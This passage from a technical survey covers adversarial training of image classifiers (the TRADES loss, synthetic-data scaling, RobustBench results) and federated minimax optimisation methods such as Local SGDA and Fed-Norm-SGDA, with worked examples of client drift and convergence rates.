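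Another remedy is to train on more varied images. Wang, Li and colleagues replaced ImageNet's 1.28 million images with a superset of about 13 million but kept the total number of training samples the same, so the network trained on each image fewer times. Robust accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. Using a larger network also helped more with the extra data. Their "huge" model beat their "large" one by only 0.2 points on the smaller dataset, but by 2.2 points on the larger one with a longer schedule. For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough artificial images that the networks used to fit their scaling laws trained on nearly every example only once.

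### The TRADES loss

Robust errors are of two kinds. Some images are wrong before anyone attacks them, and others are right but lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed perturbation pushes them across. Zhang, Yu and colleagues separated the two in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) and derived a loss, TRADES, with a term for each:

ℓ(θ; a, b) + β max_δ KL( p(a) ‖ p(a + δ) )

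p(a) is the list of class probabilities the network assigns to *a*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The first term penalises errors on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output within the ball, and a larger β trades clean accuracy for robustness. For the linear classifier above, the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.818 to 0.679. The divergence is 0.049, so with β = 5 the total loss is 0.201 + 0.243, or about 0.445.

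The attack in TRADES does not use the label and searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, in any direction. The divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero, so the attack cannot start there.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network using TRADES with β = 5, and it reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The network misclassified 6.3% of test images without an attack and another 20.0% only when attacked. It was larger than its predecessors and was trained on more data, so these figures do not isolate the effect of TRADES.

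### Is one perturbation enough to find a descent direction?

The standard loop computes its gradient at a single perturbation of each image. Latorre and colleagues showed that a step against such a gradient can raise the worst-case loss. In the earlier example with two parameters, f(θ, δ) = 2θ_1δ + θ_2 with δ in [−1, 1], the step from the origin to (−2η, −η) raises the worst-case loss.

Another step more than undoes the increase. At (−2η, −η) the worst perturbation is δ = −1 and the gradient is (−2, 1), so the next step leads to (0, −2η), where Φ is 2η below its starting value. The path zigzags across the kink while making progress along it, so a hundred steps lower Φ by 100η even though every other step raises it. Similarly, the theorem of Lin and colleagues for concave problems bounds an average over the whole run and does not require every step to make progress. The step size must be small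 because the zigzag's width is proportional to η.

This reply assumes that the attack finds an exact maximiser each time, which PGD on a deep network doesn't guarantee. For deep networks, the main evidence is still the steady fall in training loss that Mądry and colleagues observed. Fresh random starts may also help, since an image whose attack failed in one epoch is attacked from a different starting point in the next. The objection therefore rules out claiming that every step is a descent step, but it gives little reason to expect training to fail.

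### Should the attacker use a different loss?

Robey and colleagues argue that maximising cross-entropy can miss perturbations that cause a mistake. They propose that the attacker instead maximise the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.

The evidence is mixed on how much this matters in practice. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 network with a margin loss. Accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps, slightly higher than the 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy, so the margin attack found no extra mistakes on that network. But in the one-step experiment, accuracy was nine points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which shows that a plain PGD attack can miss many mistakes. The choice of loss alone cannot explain that gap, because AutoAttack combines an attack on cross-entropy, one on a rescaled margin, one that looks for the nearest decision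 boundary, and one that uses no gradients.

One drawback of the proposal is the computation it requires. The direct way to maximise the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one is to run a separate attack for every wrong class and keep the most successful, which takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Robey and colleagues reported robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, without robust overfitting. Avoiding that overfitting is a real advantage, but the highest scores on both datasets still come from networks trained on a single loss. TRADES counts as single-loss training because its clean term does not depend on δ, so the attack can maximise the same expression that training minimises.

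### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Progress on CIFAR-10 since 2017 has come largely from training on synthetic images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at r = 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 73.71% with 300 million synthetic images, mixing in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then reached 75.28% without a new training method, by inserting operators into an already robust network. These operators suppress small deviations of each internal feature from its mean, which removes much of what an attacker's perturbation adds. That is still the top result on the RobustBench list. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the list's newest entry dated from 2024.

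| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million synthetic images | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | None | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | About 1.3 billion web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

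The last row is the largest model of Wang, Li and colleagues, with a billion parameters. Its web images had captions instead of labels, and a fixed text encoder turned the captions into targets. The model was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks but also kept 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length 2. Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet with synthetic data. The two results are too close to rank, since Wang, Li and colleagues measured theirs on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

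ImageNet scores are not far below those for CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, partly because the perturbation radius is smaller. Robust training still lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet. Across the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, Bunzel measured an average loss of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same architecture.

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) question whether the gains from synthetic data reflect general robustness. A generator that produces many millions of small images will produce some that closely resemble particular test images, and they found that robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images gave about the same robustness as training on all of them. That experiment overstates the problem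 in one respect, because selecting that 1% requires knowing the test set. But the correlation is a good reason to check these networks on newly collected images before treating their scores as evidence of general robustness.

### How much further scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked what more data and larger networks could still achieve. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the worst-case test loss with a formula of the form

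A/N^u + B/D^v + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, u and v are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The fit gave useful advice at practical sizes. It indicated that the 2023 record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network with 79 million parameters in place of 267 million then scored 71.59%, almost a point higher, for the same amount of training computation. It also put the computation needed to reach human performance at about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and it assumes that training methods do not improve.

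The test itself may cause the ceiling. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, because the perturbation had left no recognisable object or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The study had only three human raters, all from the team, and the images were chosen to fool a network rather than a person. Still, it suggests that some changes within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 alter what a small picture shows.

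## What changes when clients take several steps between communications?

If *n* clients averaged their gradients after every step, they would be running ordinary SGDA with a larger batch, and the single-machine theory would apply unchanged. Taking τ steps between exchanges reduces communication but introduces a new error. To isolate this error, suppose that every client takes part in every round, has equal weight and takes the same number of steps.

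### Local SGDA

Deng and Mahdavi (2021), in *Local Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, extended federated averaging to minimax problems. One round of their method, Local SGDA, goes as follows:

1. The server sends θ and δ to every client, and client *i* copies them into θ_i and δ_i.
2. Client *i* draws a mini-batch of its own data and computes both gradients of f_i at (θ_i, δ_i).
3. It moves both variables at once:

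   θ_i ← θ_i − η ∇_θ f_i(θ_i, δ_i)

   δ_i ← δ_i + ρη ∇_δ f_i(θ_i, δ_i)

4. After τ repetitions of steps 2 and 3, it sends θ_i and δ_i to the server.
5. The server averages the θ_i to get the new θ, and the δ_i to get the new δ.

After T rounds, each client has taken K = τT steps. With τ = 1, the method is SGDA on the average loss F. The server averages δ as well as θ, so the method requires an adversary variable that all clients share.

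### Client drift

The new error appears even without an attacker. Suppose client 1 has the loss θ²/2, with curvature 1 and its optimum at θ = 0, and client 2 has the loss 3(θ − 1)²/2, with curvature 3 and its optimum at θ = 1. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.75, where the two gradients, 0.75 and −0.75, cancel.

With η = 0.1, each local step multiplies client 1's distance from its own optimum by 0.9, and client 2's by 0.7. Suppose a round of τ = 10 steps starts at the right answer, 0.75. Client 1 ends at 0.26, client 2 ends at 0.99, and their average is 0.63. Later rounds move θ a little further, and it settles near 0.60.

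Client 2 starts with the steeper loss, but it gets close to its optimum within a few steps and then hardly moves, while client 1 keeps moving. The average therefore gives client 2's curvature too little weight. The method settles at 0.75 for τ = 1, 0.67 for τ = 5 and 0.60 for τ = 10. As τ grows further, each client ends up near its own optimum, and the average approaches 0.5 whatever the curvatures are. If the curvatures were equal, 0.5 would be correct and drift would do no harm here.

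Smaller steps reduce the error. With η = 0.01 and τ = 10, θ settles at 0.733. For small η the error is proportional to η(τ − 1), so the squared gradient where θ settles is proportional to η²(τ − 1)². The convergence bounds for Local SGDA contain a term of the same form.

### Why a drifting δ makes matters worse

In a minimax problem, clients that agree completely about θ can still end up with the wrong θ. Take the losses

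f_1(θ, δ) = θ²/2 + θδ − δ²/2

f_2(θ, δ) = θ²/2 + θδ − 3(δ − 1)²/2

Both clients have the same gradient with respect to θ, which is θ + δ, so if δ stayed fixed they would make identical updates to θ and would not drift. The solution to the average problem is θ = −0.5 and δ = 0.5. But with both step sizes at 0.1 and τ = 10, Local SGDA settles at θ = −0.40 and δ = 0.37. By the end of each round, client 1's δ_i has moved to −0.07 and client 2's to 0.81, so the two clients have been training their θ_i against different attackers.

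Descent ascent can also push local copies apart even when all clients have the same loss. When gradient descent minimises a smooth convex function, a small enough step never increases the distance between two points. But on f(θ, δ) = θδ, a simultaneous descent ascent step with both step sizes at 0.1 increases the distance between any two copies by about 0.5%, so small differences caused by sampling noise grow during the round.

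For this reason, Deng and Mahdavi could not reuse the known drift bounds for minimisation. They considered clients with identical data distributions and losses that are strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ. With equal step sizes η, they bounded the average squared distance between the local variables and their mean by order

τ (1 + (L − μ)η)^{2τ} η²σ²

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient noise. The middle factor can grow exponentially with τ. It is about 7 when τη(L − μ) = 1 and about 400 when that product is 3. If τη is small enough, the factor is close to a constant and the bound matches the best one for minimisation.

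### Noise within clients and differences between them

Two constants measure how far a local gradient can mislead. The first, σ_L, concerns the mini-batches at a single client. Sharma and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that the notation here follows, assume that a stochastic gradient is correct on average and that

E‖∇f_i(θ, δ; ξ) − ∇f_i(θ, δ)‖² ≤ β_L²‖∇f_i(θ, δ)‖² + σ_L²

where ξ is the random sample. Most other papers set β_L = 0, which makes σ_L² a plain bound on the variance.

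Data heterogeneity, σ_G, concerns the differences between clients. In its simplest form, the assumption is that the average of ‖∇f_i − ∇F‖² over the clients is at most σ_G² at every θ and δ. This is stronger than it looks. In the first drift example, each client's gradient differs from the average gradient by |1.5 − θ|, which has no upper limit, so even two quadratics with different curvatures violate it. Sharma and colleagues use a weaker condition, which for equally weighted clients is

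(1/n) Σ ‖∇_θ f_i‖² ≤ β_G²‖∇_θ F‖² + σ_G²

and they assume the same for the gradients in δ. If all clients have the same loss, β_G = 1 and σ_G = 0. The two quadratics satisfy this condition with β_G² = 2 and σ_G² = 0.75. At θ = 0.75 the average gradient is zero while the clients' gradients are ±0.75, so σ_G cannot be smaller than 0.75.

Clients need more communication rounds when their data distributions differ. For losses that are strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ, Deng and Mahdavi proved that K local steps on each of *n* clients reduce the squared distance from the solution to order 1/(nK), up to logarithmic factors. This takes about n log K rounds if the clients' data distributions are identical and about √(nK) if they differ. For 100 clients and a million steps each, that is about 1,400 rounds compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

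### How many local steps the proofs allow

Neural networks are not convex in θ, and for them the first guarantees were weak. If the loss is strongly concave in δ, the 2021 analysis gives a bound of order κ⁸/(n^{1/3}ε⁴) rounds to reach ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ ε. Sharma, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Minimax Optimization*, reduced this to κ³/ε³ without changing the algorithm. Their proof needs only the PL condition in δ, and only for the average loss F. With ρ of order κ², they bound the expected squared gradient of Φ by order

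κ² [ Δ/(ρηK) + ρησ_L²/n ] + κ²(τ − 1)²(ρη)²(σ_L² + σ_G²)

where Δ is again the amount by which Φ starts above its minimum. The terms in square brackets are the error of SGDA with an exchange after every step. The last term is the price of local steps. It vanishes at τ = 1 and otherwise grows as the square of both τ − 1 and the step size, as in the drift example.

An ascent step ρη of order √(n/K) balances the bracketed terms. Reaching accuracy ε then takes K = κ⁴/(nε⁴) steps per client, so doubling the number of clients halves the steps each one takes. The drift term stays below ε² if clients take at most about τ = κ/(nε) steps between communications. At that limit, training takes K/τ = κ³/ε³ rounds. For example, with n = 10, κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, each client takes ten million steps over a million rounds, with ten steps per round.

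Taking several local steps also reduced communication in experiments. Sharma and colleagues trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, divided very unevenly among 20 clients. The adversary weighted the ten classes to emphasise those with the highest loss. Clients that took five or ten local steps needed far fewer communication rounds to reach 50% accuracy on the worst class than clients that communicated after every step. Adding momentum, which averages recent gradients, helped further in practice but did not improve the proved rate.

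### Separate step sizes for clients and server

Under plain averaging, one step size controls both how far the clients drift and how much progress the server makes in a round. A server step size γ separates the two:

θ ← θ + γ(θ̄ − θ)

Here θ̄ is the average of the local models, and γ = 1 gives plain averaging. The server updates δ the same way, with a separate step size.

In the drift example, the method converges to 0.60 with a client step size of 0.1 and γ = 1, and each round shrinks the distance to that limit to 19% of its previous value. Cutting the client step size to 0.01 moves the limit to 0.733, which is more accurate, but each round then leaves 82% of the distance. Raising γ to 5 reduces this to 10%, which is faster than with the original settings, and does not move the limit because γ does not affect where θ̄ equals θ.

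In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used separate step sizes to reduce the number of rounds to κ²/ε² under strong concavity or the PL condition. Each client still computes κ⁴/(nε⁴) gradients. Haibo Yang and colleagues had reached the 1/ε² rate in 2022 with their method SAGDA. In the numerical example above, the number of rounds falls from a million to 10,000, with 1,000 local steps in each.

This is a large improvement over the earlier bound, but it does not show that local steps are better than large batches. As the client step size shrinks, the local variables barely move during a round, so all τ gradients are computed at almost the same point. The round is then close to one SGDA step with a batch τ times as large. Under Lin and colleagues' rates for strongly concave problems, *n* clients that share the work of each large batch and communicate once per batch need κ²/ε² rounds and κ³/(nε⁴) gradients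 per client, with no drift. A fair experiment would therefore compare τ local steps with a single step on τ times as many samples, rather than a single step on the same batch size.

### Local SGDA+

Without strong concavity or the PL condition, the worst δ can jump after a tiny change in θ, and an attacker who follows a moving θ may never catch up. The classical remedy is to stop θ, solve the attacker's problem to some chosen accuracy, and then move θ again. Deng and Mahdavi wanted to avoid this inner loop and the extra accuracy setting. Their variant Local SGDA+ keeps a snapshot θ̂ of the averaged parameters and changes only the ascent step:

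δ_i ← δ_i + ρη ∇_δ f_i(θ̂, δ_i)

Clients keep updating the parameters θ_i as in Local SGDA, while δ_i moves towards the worst perturbation for the fixed snapshot θ̂. The server replaces θ̂ at regular intervals. Local SGDA+ makes these blocks part of the algorithm, whereas Lin and colleagues used them only in their proof for concave problems. Clients now have to store a second copy of the network and run separate backward passes for the two gradients, because they compute them at different parameters.

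For concave problems, Sharma and colleagues proved in 2022 that Local SGDA+ needs 1/(nε⁸) gradients per client and 1/ε⁷ communication rounds, so clients may take only about 1/(nε) steps between rounds. *Solving A Class of Non-Convex Minimax Optimization in Federated Learning* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) added server step sizes and obtained a bound of 1/ε⁶ rounds. In the same year, Sharma and colleagues obtained a bound of 1/ε⁴ rounds for a very similar method.

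The last two results are hard to reconcile. Let *u* and *v* be the total descent and ascent step sizes over one round, and let each snapshot last S rounds. Without noise and constants, the bound of Wu and colleagues has the form

1/(uT) + uS + 1/(vS)

The middle term reflects how far θ moves from the snapshot, and the last term is the attacker's remaining gap to the worst loss at the snapshot. Wu and colleagues require *v* to be at most of order 1/L, the usual limit for stable ascent. For every term to be of order ε², S must then be about 1/ε² and *u* about ε⁴, which gives T = 1/ε⁶. Under this bound, finishing in 1/ε⁴ rounds would require *v* to be of order 1/ε², far above the limit. The faster rate either relies on progress made during local steps, which this bound omits, or is too optimistic for this method.

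For one-point concave problems, the 2023 rate of 1/ε⁴ also requires all clients to share the same worst δ at every θ. Clients with different data would rarely satisfy this requirement.

### Variance reduction

Separate step sizes reduce the number of rounds but leave the number of gradients at order 1/ε⁴. Momentum-based variance reduction lowers the second figure. Each client keeps a running estimate *g* of its gradient. After moving from x_old to x_new, where *x* stands for θ and δ together, it draws a sample ξ and sets

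g ← ∇f_i(x_new; ξ) + (1 − α)(g − ∇f_i(x_old; ξ))

If α = 1, this is the ordinary stochastic gradient. If α is small, the client mostly keeps its old estimate and adds the change in the gradient between the two points, measured on a single sample. That change has little noise when the points are close together, because most of the sampling error appears in both gradients and cancels.

Wu and colleagues used such estimates for both variables in their method FedSGDA-M. Under the PL condition, it needs κ³/(nε³) gradients per client and κ²/ε² rounds. *Adaptive Federated Minimax Optimization with Lower Complexities* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) obtains 1/ε³ gradients and 1/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, but does not work out the dependence on κ. Its method FGDA uses one step size for all parameters, while a second version, AdaFGDA, gives each parameter its own step size based on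 the size of its recent gradients. The server calculates these step sizes, and all clients use the same ones during a round because using different ones could push the local models further apart.

Variance reduction therefore saves computation but not rounds. It also doubles the size of each message, because clients send their gradient estimates along with θ and δ. Each local step needs two gradients of the same sample. The main extra assumption is that the loss is smooth for individual samples (in the version of Wu and colleagues, on average over the samples), whereas Local SGDA needs only each client's average loss to be smooth. Without the stronger condition, 1/ε⁴ is the best possible rate even for plain minimisation. The 1/ε³ results rely on that condition, so they do not contradict this limit. Huang and colleagues also assume that the gradients of any two clients differ by at most a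 fixed amount everywhere, which again excludes the two quadratics.

They compared their methods with Local SGDA on AUC maximisation, which trains a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones. Each group of clients held different classes, and only 5% of the examples were positive. Local SGDA did not converge on either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. It did produce usable results in the AUC experiments of Wu and colleagues, who divided the data evenly, though FedSGDA-M did better. Drift is a plausible reason for the difference between the two studies, but they also used different networks and chose step sizes differently.

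### Smoothing

*Stochastic Smoothed Gradient Descent Ascent for Federated Minimax Optimization* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothed GDA to many clients. In its method, FESS-GDA, clients take the same descent and ascent steps as in Local SGDA. The server keeps the slowly moving centre *z* and pulls θ towards it after averaging the local models. Clients never need *z*, so smoothing adds nothing to the messages.

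Under the PL condition, FESS-GDA needs κ²/(nε⁴) gradients per client and κ/ε² rounds, the fewest rounds of the methods discussed here. The guarantee is initially for a stationary pair (θ, δ). Converting that pair into a stationary point of Φ takes further work, which is negligible only when ε is below about κ^{−3/2}, or 0.001 at κ = 100.

FESS-GDA needs 1/ε⁴ rounds for concave problems. Smoothed GDA with exact gradients also takes 1/ε⁴ steps on one machine, so this rate does not raise the difficulty that the Local SGDA+ rate does. When the loss is the largest of finitely many smooth functions, the number of rounds falls to 1/ε² if the solutions satisfy a regularity condition and θ stays bounded.

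Shen and colleagues also relax two earlier assumptions. They require the average loss to be concave in δ, but not each client's loss. FESS-GDA also projects δ back into the allowed set, whereas earlier proofs assumed that δ stays bounded. Shen and colleagues still use the simple form of the heterogeneity assumption, and users have to tune two more settings, the strength of the pull and the speed of the centre.

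In one experiment, ten clients trained a very small generative adversarial network to imitate a one-dimensional normal distribution. FESS-GDA converged faster than the unsmoothed methods. Its lead grew when the term that makes the problem strongly concave was weakened, which raises κ. This agrees with the theory's dependence on κ. However, the clients held even shares of the same data, so the experiment provides little evidence about drift.

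The table gives the order of the number of gradients per client and the number of communication rounds needed to make Φ stationary. When neither strong concavity nor the PL condition holds, these are the numbers needed to make the Moreau envelope of Φ stationary. The table assumes full client participation and omits σ_L, σ_G and other constants.

| Attacker's problem | Method | Gradients per client | Rounds |
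|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Local SGDA, 2021 analysis | κ¹²/(nε⁶) | κ⁸/(n^{1/3}ε⁴) |
| Strongly concave or PL | Local SGDA, 2022 analysis | κ⁴/(nε⁴) | κ³/ε³ |
| Strongly concave or PL | Separate step sizes, 2023 | κ⁴/(nε⁴) | κ²/ε² |
| Strongly concave or PL | FedSGDA-M | κ³/(nε³) | κ²/ε² |
| Strongly concave or PL | FESS-GDA, small ε | κ²/(nε⁴) | κ/ε² |
| Concave | Local SGDA+, 2022 analysis | 1/(nε⁸) | 1/ε⁷ |
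| Concave | Snapshot and server steps, Wu and colleagues | 1/(nε⁸) | 1/ε⁶ |
| Concave | Snapshot and server steps, Sharma and colleagues | 1/(nε⁸) | 1/ε⁴ |
| Concave | FESS-GDA | 1/(nε⁸) | 1/ε⁴ |
| One-point concave | Local SGDA+, 2021 analysis | 1/ε¹² | n^{1/6}/ε⁸ |
| One-point concave | Local SGDA+, 2022 analysis | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁷ |
| One-point concave | FESS-GDA | 1/(nε⁸) | 1/ε⁴ |

### Heavy-tailed noise

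All these rates assume that the gradient noise has a finite variance. If the noise is heavy-tailed, very large gradients are common enough that no finite σ_L exists, and a single mini-batch can undo much of a client's progress. Local training may contribute to this, as *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (2026) cites experiments in which data heterogeneity and local updates produced heavy-tailed noise.

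Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, replaced the variance bound with

E‖∇f_i(θ, δ; ξ) − ∇f_i(θ, δ)‖^s ≤ σ^s

for some *s* above 1 and at most 2. The usual assumption is the case s = 2, and smaller values allow heavier tails. Their method Fed-NSGDA-M makes three changes to Local SGDA:

- **Fixed step length.** A client divides its update direction by that direction's length, so an enormous gradient moves it no further than a small one. This is unrelated to dividing a client's whole update by its number of steps, which corrects for unequal local work.
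- **Momentum.** Fixing the length of each raw gradient could reverse the average direction. If a gradient is 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, its mean is 1.2, but the mean of its sign is −0.6. The method therefore averages gradients over time before fixing the length.
- **Control variates.** Each client adds to its gradient the difference between all clients' average gradient in the previous round and its own.

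Control variates directly correct drift. In the example with two quadratics, if θ is at the true optimum of 0.75 and the stored gradients come from the same point, client 1's gradient of 0.75 becomes 0.75 + (0 − 0.75) = 0, and client 2's also becomes zero. With plain gradient steps, neither client would then leave the optimum, however large τ is. With this correction, the proof requires no bound on heterogeneity.

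The tradeoff is slower convergence. Under the PL condition, Zhang and Gao's first method needs (κ/ε)^{3s/(2(s−1))} rounds. At s = 2 this is κ³/ε³, which matches the 2022 result for Local SGDA but is worse than the κ²/ε² achieved with separate step sizes. At s = 1.5 it is (κ/ε)^{4.5}. Their second method, FedMuon-DA, has the same rate and is meant for matrix variables. It uses the Muon optimiser, which sets all the nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix to one so that no single direction dominates the step. Both methods beat existing ones in text classification experiments, but Zhang and Gao did not test adversarially trained image classifiers.

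## What goes wrong when clients do unequal amounts of local work?

The analyses of the methods with several local steps apply when every client takes the same number of steps, τ. If client *i* instead takes τ_i steps, plain averaging gives more influence to the clients that do more work, and training approaches the solution of a different problem.

### Why local work differs

In federated averaging, each client makes a fixed number of passes over its data, so τ_i is proportional to the amount of data it has. If the server instead gives every client the same amount of time, τ_i depends on the device's speed. Background processes, outages and memory limits change that speed from one round to the next (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*). Devices also differ in network reliability, storage and battery level (*Theoretical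 Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, 2026).

Requiring every client to do equal work wastes time. Suppose one phone completes two steps in the time another completes five. If both must stop after two, the faster phone is idle for 60% of the round, and together they complete four steps instead of seven. Adversarial training lengthens the wait because seven-step PGD makes each training step take about 5.7 times as long. A phone that would finish one minute late in ordinary training therefore finishes almost six minutes late. Dropping slow phones avoids the delay, but if the server keeps dropping the same ones, the model never fits their data.

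### How plain averaging changes the objective

If the step size η is small, client *i*'s gradients hardly change during a round, and its τ_i steps move θ by about −ητ_i∇_θ f_i. The server averages these movements with the intended weights p_i, which gives

θ ← θ − η Σ p_i τ_i ∇_θ f_i = θ − η τ_eff Σ w_i ∇_θ f_i

where

τ_eff = Σ p_j τ_j and w_i = p_i τ_i / τ_eff

The same weights appear in the update of δ, so one round of Local SGDA is close to a single descent-ascent step of size ητ_eff on F̃ = Σ w_i f_i, rather than on the intended objective F = Σ p_i f_i. The effective weights w_i equal the p_i only if all clients take the same number of steps. When they differ, the mismatch is harmless only if the clients' losses are alike.

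With a fixed number of passes, p_i and τ_i are both proportional to the size of the client's dataset, so w_i is proportional to the square of that size. Under plain averaging, a client with 600 examples therefore counts 36 times as much as one with 100, when it should count only six times as much.

Wang and colleagues identified this problem in minimisation, and Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that it carries over to minimax problems.

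### Two clients that agree about θ

Take two equally weighted clients with the losses

f_i(θ, δ) = θ²/2 + δ(θ − c_i) − δ²/2

where c_1 = 0 and c_2 = 4. The gradients are θ + δ with respect to θ, and θ − c_i − δ with respect to δ. Averaging the two losses replaces c_i by 2, and both gradients of the average are zero at θ = 1 and δ = −1.

If client 1 takes two local steps per round and client 2 takes five, their effective weights are 2/7 and 5/7, so the weighted average of the c_i is 20/7 instead of 2. With small step sizes, plain averaging settles at about (1.43, −1.43).

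If a round starts at the right answer, (1, −1), the gradient with respect to θ is zero on both clients. The gradient with respect to δ is 2 on client 1 and −2 on client 2, so these should cancel. But client 1 adds up two gradients of about 2, and client 2 adds up five of about −2. The totals are about 4 and −10, which average about −3, so δ moves down. This makes θ + δ negative, so the descent step in the next round raises θ.

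The bias enters only through the maximised variable, δ. The constants c_i do not appear in the gradient with respect to θ, and at any given θ and δ the two clients would update θ identically. The trained θ still ends up 43% too large, because it has adapted to a δ that mostly reflects client 2's objective.

### How Fed-Norm-SGDA corrects the weights

Sharma and colleagues remove the factor τ_i before averaging. If every client takes part, one round of their method, Fed-Norm-SGDA, goes as follows:

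1. The server sends θ and δ to the clients.
2. Client *i* takes τ_i local descent ascent steps. It adds up the gradients it used, separately for θ and for δ, multiplying each by the weight its local method gave to it. In ordinary SGDA every weight is 1.
3. The client divides both sums by the total A_i of those weights, which is τ_i in ordinary SGDA, and sends the results g_{θ,i} and g_{δ,i} to the server.
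4. The server averages them with the intended weights p_i.
5. It multiplies the averages by τ_eff = Σ p_i A_i and takes the step

   θ ← θ − γη τ_eff Σ p_i g_{θ,i}

   δ ← δ + γρη τ_eff Σ p_i g_{δ,i}

where γ is again the server step size. The rescaling in the last step restores the length that the update had under plain averaging. Without it, a client's five steps would move the model no further than one. Because τ_eff is the same for every client, it has no effect on which objective the method solves.

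In the example, the clients now send average gradients of 2 and −2 for δ. These cancel, and (1, −1) stays where it is.

The idea comes from FedNova, a method by Wang and colleagues that normalises updates in the same way for minimisation. They compared it with an earlier method, FedProx, which pulls each local model back towards the θ it started from. The pull reduces the influence of early gradients in a long run, which reduces the mismatch. If each step undoes a tenth of the distance moved so far, the gradient weights add up to 1.9 over two steps and 4.1 over five, a ratio of 2.2 instead of 2.5. A stronger pull brings the ratio closer to one, but each round then makes less progress.

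Sharma and colleagues' second method, Fed-Norm-SGDA+, is for losses that are concave but not strongly concave in δ. It combines the same normalisation with the snapshot from Local SGDA+.

### Why momentum needs a different divisor

With local momentum, a client's step is a running sum of its past gradients, in which each gradient fades by a factor ϱ per step. An early gradient then contributes to every later step of the round. If the client starts each round with an empty sum, the total weight of its gradients is

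A_i = [ τ_i − ϱ(1 − ϱ^{τ_i})/(1 − ϱ) ] / (1 − ϱ)

For ϱ = 0.9, two steps have a total weight of 2.9 and five steps have 13.1. Client 2 therefore has 4.5 times the influence of client 1, instead of 2.5 times, and plain averaging in the example would settle at about (1.64, −1.64). Dividing by the number of steps would still leave the clients with weights in the ratio 1.45 to 2.63, and θ would settle at 1.29. Dividing by A_i gives the correct answer, even when only one client uses momentum.

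### How large the uncorrected error can be

Let δ⋆(θ) be the worst δ under the intended objective F, and δ̃⋆(θ) the worst under F̃. For losses that are strongly concave in δ, Sharma and colleagues bound the smallest squared gradient of Φ over T rounds by

2(2χ²β_G² + 1)ε_opt + 4χ²σ_G² + (4L²/T) Σ ‖δ⋆(θ_t) − δ̃⋆(θ_t)‖²

where

χ² = Σ (p_i − w_i)² / w_i

Here ε_opt is the remaining optimisation error on the wrong objective, including the sampling error when only some clients take part. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the effective weights are from the intended ones. It is zero when they agree and grows fastest when a client has much less influence than it should. In the example, it is 0.225.

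Of the two remaining terms, the one with σ_G² arises because the server combines the clients' gradients for θ with the wrong weights. Even if both objectives had the same worst δ, this would leave an error of Σ (p_i − w_i)∇_θ f_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of this error by χ² times the weighted average of the squared client gradients. The last term arises because the attacker also maximizes the wrongly weighted objective, so the model trains against the wrong δ.

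In the example, all of the error comes from this shift in the maximiser. The intended worst δ is θ − 2, and the worst δ under F̃ is θ − 20/7, so they differ by 0.857 at every θ. At θ = 1.43, the slope of Φ is also 0.857, and its square is 0.735. The bound is much larger than 0.735. It uses one σ_G for both variables, here with σ_G² = 4, so it adds 3.6 for a disagreement about θ that does not exist. The shift term adds another 5.9.

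Longer training does not remove either term. Only the first exists in minimisation, and Wang and colleagues constructed a minimisation problem in which the final squared gradient is of order χ²σ_G². The error can be larger in a minimax problem. If F is μ-strongly concave in δ and δ has no active constraint, the squared shift is at most χ²σ_G²/μ², so the second term, which is 4L² times the squared shift, is at most 4κ²χ²σ_G². At κ = 10 this bound is a hundred times the first term, though many problems will stay far below it.

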